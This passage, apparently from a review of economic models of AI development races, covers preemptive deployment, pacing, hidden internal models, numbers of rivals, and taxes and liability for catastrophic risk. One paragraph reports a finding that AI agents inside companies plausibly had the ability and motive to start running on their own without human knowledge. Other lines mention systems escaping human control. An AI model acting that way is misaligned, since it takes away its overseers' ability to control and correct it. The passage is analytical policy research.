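If V is 4 and D is 20, the leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower expects to lose 4. Each would rather lead, so they race to deploy. With an even chance of deploying first, each expects to lose 2.9, although both would have lost nothing if neither had deployed.

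Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold and the leader's break-even the "suicide region". Doubling D doubles the width of this range, because the break-even rises and the preemption threshold doesn't change. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, his version of the argument for general readers, he describes the risk of ruin as a "cost of doing business". He also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would slow the race by showing everyone how bad a larger one could be.

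The probability of catastrophe, p, still affects the preemption threshold because a catastrophe would also destroy the leader's prize, but the effect is small. If p rose from 20% to 50%, the threshold would rise only from 1.25 to 2, while the leader's break-even would rise from 6.25 to 22.

Tan's proof that the range exists contains a mistake. It gives a condition that depends on V, although neither threshold does. With a V of 10, that condition would require D to be above 35, so it would wrongly rule out the range in the example, where D is 20. The correct condition follows from comparing the thresholds. If the follower gets a share f of the prize, and f is less than a half, the preemption threshold is I/[(1 − 2f)(1 − p)] and the leader's break-even is (I + pD)/[(1 − f)(1 − p)]. The preemption threshold is lower when

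pD > fI/(1 − 2f)

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero and any risk of catastrophe is enough. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, D must exceed about 1.7 in the example. The mistake therefore does not affect Tan's main result.

### How early a race can make a release

Because the shared loss cancels out, Tan's rivals act like companies that would lose nothing in a catastrophe. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models such companies. Their AI becomes better and safer the longer they work on it, but the first to release gets most of the market.

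Suppose the first company gets 70% of the market, companies discount future profits at 10% a year, and each year of work removes about 39% of an AI's remaining flaws. In Qi's formulas, a company with no rival would release after 3.6 years, when further improvement would no longer be worth the wait. With two companies, the first release would come after about seven months. A planner would wait 4.3 years if completely undeveloped AIs would do twice as much harm as perfect ones would do good.

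In this example, preemption accounts for 3 years of lost time, and ignoring the harm to others accounts for 0.7 years. If that harm were ten times as large, the planner would wait 5.8 years, and the two causes would contribute much more equally.

### The party that thinks itself safer

Tan also considers a party that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own risk at p and its rival's at p′, leading is better than following when

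(1 − p)V + D(p′ − p) > I

Tan calls the extra term, D(p′ − p), the "saviour premium". Suppose D is 20, and the party thinks its own risk is 20% and its rival's is 25%. The premium is then 1, which is enough to cover the whole investment. The party would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it, to keep its rival from deploying first.

The size of the catastrophe now matters again, but a larger one gives the party more reason to hurry. The people who fear a catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to race if they also distrust their rivals. Tan's examples include Elon Musk, who founded xAI partly because he thought OpenAI and Google were building AI with the wrong aims.

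Deploying early to preempt a rival is sometimes reasonable. If the rival is about to deploy a system with a 25% risk of catastrophe, deploying one with a 20% risk first makes everyone safer. But if the rival has only a 50% chance of deploying, holding back leaves a risk of 12.5%, and going first raises it to 20%. Both rivals may also believe that their own system is the safer one, so each rushes to deploy first in order to reduce the risk to the world.

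### When neither deploys

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither party deploys. Let q be the chance that the rival will also hold back. A party that waits then loses nothing with probability q, and loses pD on average otherwise. If deploying now would certainly beat the rival, it is the better choice only when

V > (I + qpD)/(1 − p)

The next table gives this threshold for the same example.

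| Chance that the rival also waits | Threshold if D is 20 | Threshold if D is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 6.25 | 11.25 |

The top row shows Tan's result, where the rival is certain to deploy. In every other row, a worse catastrophe makes a party more reluctant to deploy. With a V of 4, a party will wait if it is at least 55% confident that its rival will too. If D doubles, 28% confidence is enough. A frightening accident could therefore still slow the race if each side had some hope that the other would react the same way.

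Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. In his nuclear case, a state that waits survives because the threat of retaliation keeps its enemy from striking. The threshold he derives for a first strike has the same formula as the leader's break-even point in the AI race, so the two cases differ only in what he assumes happens to a party that waits.

Some leaders of AI companies say their choices depend on what their rivals do. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that he answered "I think so", and that Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The next month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's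 chief scientist, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Both statements are what one would expect from people who would wait if their rivals did but think that unlikely.

Tan's thresholds also leave out the benefit of waiting for a safer system. He assumes that AI becomes safer as research continues, but he compares leading and following at a single moment. With a V of 4 and a D of 20, the two parties together would gain from deployment once the risk fell below about 7%, but neither can wait for that unless the other does too.

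Tan's planner counts only the two racers. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so if they were the racers, the world's loss would be about 200 instead of 40. Counting everyone would raise the planner's threshold from 11.25 to about 51 if nobody else gained from the AI, or to about 15 if the leader kept 30% of the gain and the rest went to other people. The threshold would fall below the leader's own break-even only if the leader kept less than about 12% of the gain.

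### When rivals can adjust their speed

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two companies that can change speed at any moment would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' full speed. There is no danger until the more capable company's AI moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle. After that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time. The yearly chance of disaster, called the hazard, either stays constant or rises as the gap between the AI's capability and safety knowledge widens.

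A company's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and its rival's progress at full speed reduces them at a rate β, which is smaller. If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both stay level with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. They are both better off pacing when the hazard is higher than the growth they would give up, which is

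(1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose α is 10% a year, β is 6%, g is 0.5, and the hazard is constant once AI is ahead of safety. Racing gives 4% growth and pacing gives 2%, so pacing is better for both companies if the hazard is above 2% a year. If the hazard is 3% and the companies discount future profits at 5% a year, pacing is worth 33 times this year's profit and racing is worth 25 times.

Even so, the companies may race, because a company that slows down alone will fall behind a rival that doesn't. At a hazard of 3%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 5% in the example. Above that level, a company with a lead will slow down even if it expects its rival to keep racing. The danger depends only on the most capable AI, so the leader can remove the danger by slowing down, until the rival catches up.

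| Hazard in the example | What the companies can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Race |
| Between 2% and 5% | Race or pace |
| Above 5% | Pace, but not race regardless of each other |

A higher hazard therefore favours restraint, whereas in Tan's model a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose. But the hazard may have to be very high before rivals hold back. If progress affected profits ten times as strongly, the two cutoffs would be 20% and 50% a year. Companies in a booming market could then keep racing at a level of danger that everyone else would find unacceptable.

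Faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive, because companies that advance only as fast as safety does give up less growth. If g rose from a half to 0.8, the cutoffs in the original example would fall from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 3%. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. The model also takes safety progress as given, so it does not address who would pay for the research.

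Once AI is far enough ahead of safety, companies may no longer gain from pausing, because the AI stays dangerous while they wait and their profits stop growing. With a hazard of 3%, two equally capable companies will pause if safety can catch up within about 6.4 years, but they do better by racing on if it would take longer. A government that waits for clearer evidence before encouraging a pause may therefore find that the companies no longer want one.

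### Hidden models

In the setup so far, each company can see how capable its rival's AI is. In practice, companies have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that a rival learns about the model only when the company deploys it.

A company that cheats can then race in secret for the whole delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating company has a lead the rival cannot close, and it earns higher profits until a disaster happens. Cheating becomes more attractive as the delay gets longer. The table applies the formula to the example above.

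| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can still last |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 1.1 years |
| 2.2% a year | 2.2 years |
| 3% a year | 11.8 years |
| 5% a year or more | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The delays in the table shrink as the industry speeds up. If growth rates, the discount rate and the hazard were all ten times as high, the 2.2-year delay in the second row would fall to less than three months.

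Delays of that kind already occur. In early 2026, companies released several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected users, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Rivals knew those models existed, but they don't know about every model a company is training.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, and they name METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a first step, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. All four companies are American, so the arrangement would do little to reassure a Chinese developer, or to reassure the Americans about China. An evaluator that checks for danger also may not tell one company how far another has progressed.

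METR's findings also cast doubt on the model's assumption that a hidden AI system creates no risk until its company deploys it. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without any human knowing. If so, a company that raced in secret could cause a disaster before its new system had earned anything. That gives the company less reason to cheat, but the public could also face a danger it had no way of knowing about.

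Delays in learning what a rival has done are more harmful when stopping is permanent, as in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh. A company that stops loses ground and is still exposed to a disaster until its rival finds out and stops too. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if each company thinks its rival is probably the kind that will never stop. In both cases, racing forever is certain to end in disaster.

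### Which assumptions change the result

Tan's race ends with a single deployment that gives the winner everything, so nobody can reward a rival afterward for waiting or punish it for going first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company can always respond in a later period, and a company that falls behind still earns something. Tan's remedies would change the payoffs by making the leader post money that it could forfeit or by giving the follower a share of the prize.

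Competition can even make companies deploy too slowly if they can withdraw an AI that turns out to be unsafe. In the model by Choi and colleagues, releasing an AI reveals whether it is safe. When rival companies build their AIs in similar ways, one company's release also reveals whether the other's AI is safe, so each would like the other to go first.

Suppose two companies' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 45% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs 2 in liability before its owner withdraws it, and tests reveal little. A company that deploys first expects to lose 0.35 in the first period. If it keeps 60% of the market afterwards, it expects to earn 0.33 in the second period. It therefore expects to lose 0.02 overall and does not deploy first, even though the two companies together could expect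 to gain 0.20 if it did.

Choi and colleagues find that the companies can instead rush to release when the first company's advantage is larger or testing is better. Sometimes each rushes only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. Tan's comparison leaves out this possibility.

Companies can withdraw most of today's AI products. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in 2026 after it had become widely available. Companies also release new models often enough to see and respond to what their rivals do. Current competition therefore looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model than Tan's. But nobody could withdraw a system that had escaped human control, and a system that gave its owner a decisive advantage would leave rivals no chance to respond.

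Tan's model fits that last step best. The prospect of that step could also weaken restraint earlier on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies pace themselves partly for fear of starting a race, and that threat deters them less as a decisive release comes closer.

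## How the number of rivals, their closeness and their knowledge change the risk

Most of the models of restraint in the last section had two evenly matched rivals. In a real race, one company may be ahead of several others, with none of them knowing exactly how far the rest have got. Models that vary these conditions give results that seem to conflict. Adding rivals or letting a follower catch up raises the risk in some models and lowers it in others. Much of this difference comes from different assumptions about whose AI can cause the catastrophe.

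### More firms, less safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A small example shows how this can happen. Each of N equal firms puts a share v of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of coming first is its share of all the firms' speed, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability v. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 2. In equilibrium

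v = (N − 1)/(4N − 1)

A firm that speeds up slightly is more likely to win but less safe if it does. Extra rivals reduce both the improvement in its chance of winning and the expected harm from being less safe. They reduce the harm faster, because a firm's own carelessness matters only when it wins, which happens one time in N when N firms compete.

| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe | What each firm expects |
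|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 18% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 21% | −0.26 |
| 10 | 23% | −0.38 |

With three or more firms, every firm expects a loss, but none wants to quit. If one of three firms quit, the other two would still race, and the quitter's expected loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.29. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race at an expected loss.

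When each firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe falls if the number of firms is below the same cutoff and rises if it is above. A tax on chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda, a co-author of the model, told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

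Gan also finds that each lab has more reason to hurry as the number of labs grows, provided that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab instead adds danger of its own, each lab may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Why two rivals can be worse than five

Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about adding rivals beyond the second. In his model, every player ends up with a working AI and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the player with the loosest restrictions, whether or not that player wins.

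Let w be the value of winning, measured against a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. Let α (alpha) be the race's *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a technical advantage affects who wins. The players can settle on a given level of restriction only if

(N − 1)/N² × αw/(1 + w/N) ≤ survival elasticity

The left-hand side is the temptation to loosen restrictions slightly. The *survival elasticity* is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when the player with the loosest restrictions loosens them by 1%. The relevant w is that of the player who most wants to win.

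If w is 0.1 and α is 10, the left-hand side is about 0.24 for two players and 0.16 for five. A small step ahead is less likely to decide the race when there are four rivals to beat, so the benefit of recklessness shrinks as players join. Most of the cost stays the same, because a reckless player still risks its own life, however many others would die too.

If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the survival elasticity equals the odds of catastrophe. Odds of 0.24 correspond to a probability of 19%, and odds of 0.16 to 14%. A player with a w of 0.1 would accept at most a 9% risk to turn certain defeat into certain victory, yet two such players together run a 19% risk.

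Polborn's formula gives too low a risk for five players because it ensures only that no player can gain from a small change. At a 14% risk, one of the five could benefit from a larger change, loosening its restrictions by a quarter to raise its chance of winning from 20% to 70%. The lowest risk at which no player can gain from either kind of change is about 16%. The risk is still highest with two players, but by a smaller margin.

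These are also the best outcomes available. In this model, all players dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium, because one player's caution achieves nothing if the others have none.

The finding that more rivals lower the risk depends on two more assumptions. The first is that newcomers are no keener to win than existing players. If one of the five valued victory a quarter more than the rest, the risk would return to 19%. The second is that all the AIs share a single danger point, so a second system with the same restrictions adds no risk. If five systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 23%.

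In the small example above, as in the 2013 race model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. That assumption fits a race that ends with the first success. Polborn's assumption fits a world where many companies run powerful systems at once, which is closer to the present one. But his single danger point is hard to defend when companies train and guard their systems differently, so his case for more rivals is weaker than his case that the least careful rival matters most.

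### The most optimistic judge

Extra decision-makers can add risk even if none of them wants to beat the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who care only about the common good and can each take some drastic step alone. Each person estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it is harmful, the group avoids it only if nobody mistakenly judges it beneficial.

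Suppose that releasing an AI would do a net harm of 1, and that each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. With N developers judging independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

This is about 50% for four developers and 97% for twenty. The developers don't have to be biased, because the most optimistic of many honest estimates will usually be too high.

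Developers can correct for this without talking to each other. A developer who is about to act alone should treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, each of four people should act only if they estimate a net benefit of at least 1. With that rule, the chance that somebody makes the harmful release falls from 50% to 9%. A release with an actual net benefit of 1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

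AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors of judgment are likely to be similar. This weakens the curse, but it also means that consulting each other would not correct a mistake they all share. A developer in a race may also attribute a rival's restraint to weakness rather than better judgment, and so learn nothing from it.

### Leaders and followers

Rivals also differ in how advanced they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that learns enough can use the technology without danger.

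In an example using their model, both states have a 25% chance of moving up a level of knowledge in each period. The leader's well-understood version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a 35% chance of failing harmlessly. Its most powerful version almost never fails harmlessly but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The follower is one level behind and has only one version, with a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a 35% chance of failing harmlessly. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster.

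| Enmity | While the follower is one level behind | Once it has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.55 | 30% | 2.9% |

When enmity is 0.3, the follower would rather risk losing than use such a dangerous version, so it waits while the leader uses the safer one. When enmity is 0.55, the follower is willing to use it. The leader expects this, so it immediately uses its own most powerful version to act first. If the follower catches up, it has a safer version of its own, and both states act more cautiously.

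In this example, a close race is therefore much safer than an uneven one if the rivals are bitter enough, and slightly more dangerous if they are not. A follower too far behind to have any real chance would also stop gambling. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a follower is dangerous when it is behind but still capable.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a follower that races to catch up adds none. That assumption seems reasonable if the danger comes from capability itself, but less so if the follower catches up by skipping the tests that the leader ran.

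Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance, neither state uses any version while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. By their formulas, the race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If research lowers the 22% to 16%, both states use their most powerful versions immediately, and the race's overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Lowering it to 10% would still leave the overall chance at 11%.

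The result depends on the states being just cautious enough to hold back their most powerful versions before the safety improvement. If they were already using those versions, any improvement in safety would help. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using them already, so safety research is least likely to backfire between such rivals.

### Knowing where rivals stand

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how advanced the other is. In the 2013 race model, this knowledge could make a race more dangerous, because teams that learned they were close to their rivals cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to that model and find that the knowledge often makes a race safer instead.

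The model's formula for the chance of winning uses a single number, m, to measure decisiveness. In the plotted example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When m is about 6, a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by dropping a tenth of all possible precautions.

When luck matters more than that, two states that know they are close gain less by cutting corners, and both quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own strength respond more slowly, because much of the danger comes from weak states trying to catch up. It is always at least as safe for states to know nobody's strength, including their own, as to know only their own. But no government can stay that ignorant for long, because it learns its own strength by doing the research.

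Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private knowledge with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had only 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The case is evidence that false beliefs can start a race, but weaker evidence that correcting them will end it.

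Their example of public knowledge is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme, but after the launch he made it urgent, and the first American satellite followed four months later. This fits the idea that a state hurries when it learns a rival is just ahead. However, Sputnik also humiliated the United States publicly, which a secret intelligence report would not have done.

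### A race in the laboratory

There are few historical cases, but the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides some data on how people behave in a race. Players in it moved faster and earned more by developing unsafely. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest at the end won a prize worth £2. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum chance that differed between groups.

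| Maximum risk of losing everything | Players | Unsafe choices | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The planned comparison between 60% and 90% risk showed an effect of only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group chose the unsafe option more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results, and its players came from a different mix of countries, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

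The opponent's last choice had the clearest effect. If it was unsafe rather than safe, the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 65%.

When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for a player who was one step ahead (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first moves, they were about a fifth lower (p = 0.113). Players got ahead by playing unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from that of a player's earlier habits.

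An experiment like this can show that people respond to a rival's risk-taking even when nobody's life or country is at stake, but not how strongly a government would respond. These players risked only a few pounds, whereas a government has advisers, months to decide and citizens who would die in a catastrophe. Every pair also competed under the same rules and nobody played alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for unsafe choices.

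### Merging projects

In the example with limited resources, merging five firms into two would lower the risk from 21% to 14%. In Polborn's model, the same merger would raise it from 16% to 19%, and only a merger of all the firms would end the danger from racing. This difference matters for proposals to combine American companies into one national project. If China did the same, the world would have two rivals. Whether two would be safer than today's larger number would depend on whether the losers' systems could also cause a catastrophe.

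A merger can also change how close the rivals are. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a bitter race would become more dangerous if two followers merged and moved from hopelessly behind the leader to slightly behind. The race could become safer if the merger brought them level with the leader.

The case for merging is stronger when the problem is honest error. If four developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of the harmful release in the earlier example would fall from 50% to about 2%. Most of that reduction comes from making one decision instead of four, since the chance would fall to 16% even if the merged project's chief executive decided alone.

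Developers who stay separate could try to lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and a cautious government project could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, however, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would.

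### Publishing capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues' results concern openness about how capable a developer's AI is, not about how to build it. Publishing test scores should reduce risk-taking when luck still matters a great deal in the race, but may increase it when a small lead is decisive. If AI research becomes more predictable as it nears its goal, openness about who is ahead could do the most good early on and the most harm near the end.

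Publishing the methods themselves has a different effect. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward, so each bears all the danger its research adds to the labs. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, because labs publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can use whatever is public.

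Shared methods may also make companies' systems more alike. Choi and colleagues find that this similarity makes a rush to release more likely, because a company with a safe system gains most from releasing first when its rival's system is also safe and would otherwise have competed for the same customers.

The larger objection is that publication can worsen the unilateralist's curse. Gan's calculation keeps the number of labs fixed, but anyone with enough computing power can use published methods. In the earlier example, if publication increased the number of groups able to release a dangerous system from four to twenty, the chance that at least one would wrongly release it would rise from 50% to 97%, even if every group meant well.

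## Taxes and liability

In the river example, a charge of $5 million per shift led the factory's owner to stop at two shifts without anyone ordering it. Economists call such a charge a *Pigouvian tax*, after Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that taxes could make people pay for the harm they do to others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers leave out of their decisions, along with higher electricity bills and lost jobs. A tax on catastrophic risk would be harder to set than one on river pollution, which a town can measure, because the government would have to put a price on something that hasn't happened.

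### Setting the rate

Take the country from the earlier example, which receives 30% of the gain and bears 4% of the harm, and suppose that some authority could tax it. To make the country's calculation match the world's, the authority would charge it for the expected harm to others and give it credit for the expected benefit to others:

tax = p(1 − h)H − (1 − p)(1 − b)B

At a risk of 3%, the tax is the harm to others, 2.85, minus the benefit to others, 0.68, or 2.17. It lowers the project's value to the country from 0.17 to −2, which is also its value to the world, so the country doesn't build. Below a risk of about 0.7%, the benefit to others exceeds the harm and the tax becomes a subsidy, which is 0.22 at a risk of 0.5%.

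The tax also has to fall when the developer makes its system safer. The country in the earlier example refused to pay 0.07 to halve its risk a third time. With this tax, the same work would also cut its bill by about 1.2.

A tax rate in dollars is easy to calculate but hard to justify. Suppose a training run raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $82 billion. If the run takes 200 million hours of chip time, the tax is $410 per chip-hour, before any credit for benefits. If the chips rent for $3 an hour, the tax is over a hundred times the rent. But if the run raised the chance by only one in a billion, the tax would be 41 cents per chip-hour, and nobody can yet tell those two runs apart. Faivre and Cen call the probabilities and expected harms "inherently speculative".

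### What to tax

A government cannot measure the risk directly, so it has to tax something related to it, such as computing power, large training runs or sales of the finished system. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing use when the harm grows with use, and taxing an earlier stage when the harm is hard to reverse. Loss of control would be hard to reverse, so by this reasoning the tax would fall on training. A tax on sales would miss a dangerous system that its developer used only for internal research.

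Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but most of it is used for things unrelated to catastrophic risk. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that a tax on it would also make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive. He cites a standard result in economics that governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs. He also doubts that anyone could define taxable computing without either leaving loopholes or taxing every device with a processor.

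That result is about raising revenue efficiently, and it doesn't rule out taxing an input that harms others. Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle but thinks the right tax on computing could be negative, because other people learn from each company's progress. He does not weigh catastrophic risk, but in the example above he would be right at any risk below 0.7%.

A more basic problem with a flat rate is that risk may not rise in proportion to chip use. A thousand cars do about a thousand times as much harm to the climate as one car, but a thousand copies of last year's AI model may add little to the risk of losing control. Most of that risk comes from whoever builds a model more capable than any before it. Suppose the industry uses 2 billion chip-hours, and the dangerous run in the example accounts for 200 million of them. A flat tax that raised the full $82 billion would be $41 per chip-hour.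 The developer would pay only a tenth of what it should for the dangerous run, and the other nine-tenths of the tax would fall on computing that did no harm.

A government could instead charge a high tax rate only on models that go beyond the current frontier. This would also weaken the incentive to be first, which drives rivals to deploy early. But Faivre and Cen warn that companies can evade size thresholds by restructuring their work to stay just below them. A frontier tax would also miss companies behind the frontier that are dangerous for other reasons, such as releasing an older model without safeguards against its use in making weapons.

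### Computing power for safety

Safety research uses chips too, so a tax on computing makes it more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model the effect in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses X units for performance and Y for safety, then

performance = constant × X^β

odds of a safe outcome = constant × Y^α / performance^θ

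Here α measures how much extra computing improves safety, β measures how much it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When the developers are identical, raising the price of computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff for θ is 1, and a tax makes a developer halve its computing for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the odds of a safe outcome improve by 19%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16%, because the loss of safety research matters more. A developer that started with an 80% chance of a safe outcome would end with about 83% if θ is 1.5 and 77% if θ is 0.5.

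As in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a tax on chips could therefore raise or lower the risk. Here the direction depends on θ, which nobody has measured for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

A government could also make computing cheaper for one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidising the most careful developer usually lowers the risk if it is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often raises the risk if it is only slightly more worried. A government would have to be willing to favour one company and nearly end the competition, without being able to see how worried each company really was.

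### When developers and regulators disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic about its system than the regulator is. The developer can release the system to everyone at once, or try it on a limited number of users first and then decide whether to withdraw it. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but does more harm if the system is bad.

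If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, a tax equal to the damage done would produce the best outcome. This no longer holds when they disagree. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion, and the regulator expects it to cause $15 billion of damage to others, while the developer expects only $6 billion. The developer expects to keep $4 billion after paying the tax, so it goes ahead. A developer that thought harm was impossible would ignore the tax.

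Charging the regulator's estimate of $15 billion in advance would stop this release, but it would not produce a trial of the right size. Optimistic developers want larger trials than the regulator does, and the gap grows with their optimism. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it can't observe, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. A single rate per user would suit only the average developer.

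Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the trial and then use the results to approve or forbid a full release. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the limit, so they all stop at the limit and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a voluntary example. It was a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, meant to reveal risks before wider deployment.

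The result applies only to a tax with a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would work as well as the limit itself. In the model, taxes fall short only at the trial stage. When nobody can reverse a release, the best policy is either to allow it or to forbid it, and a tax that took all the revenue would have the same effect as forbidding it.

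The proposal has its own weaknesses when the harm could be catastrophic. The model assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. But a system capable of escaping human control might cause a catastrophe with only one user, or none. A successful trial also provides little evidence about a one-in-a-million danger. Finally, the model assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct, but a regulator that underestimated the risk would approve systems it should reject.

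### Where a national tax stops

A government that cared only about its own citizens would set the tax too low. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so in the earlier example a tax that covered only American deaths would be about $17 per chip-hour instead of $410. Even if this lower tax worked perfectly, it would make companies only as careful as the country, which is less careful than the planner.

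The government might not be able to charge even that much. Albrecht expects an American tax on computing to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are lower. If moving the run abroad would cost the developer $1 billion, any tax above $5 an hour would make it leave, and Americans would face the same danger without receiving the revenue. A tax on sales is harder to avoid, because a company that trains its model abroad still wants American customers. But it would not apply to a foreign government that built AI for its own use.

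Even within one country, a tax would do little to restrain a government's own AI project, because the money would only move from one part of the government to another. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that lawsuits would do little better, because the law generally shields governments from them and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial losses.

### Damages for near misses

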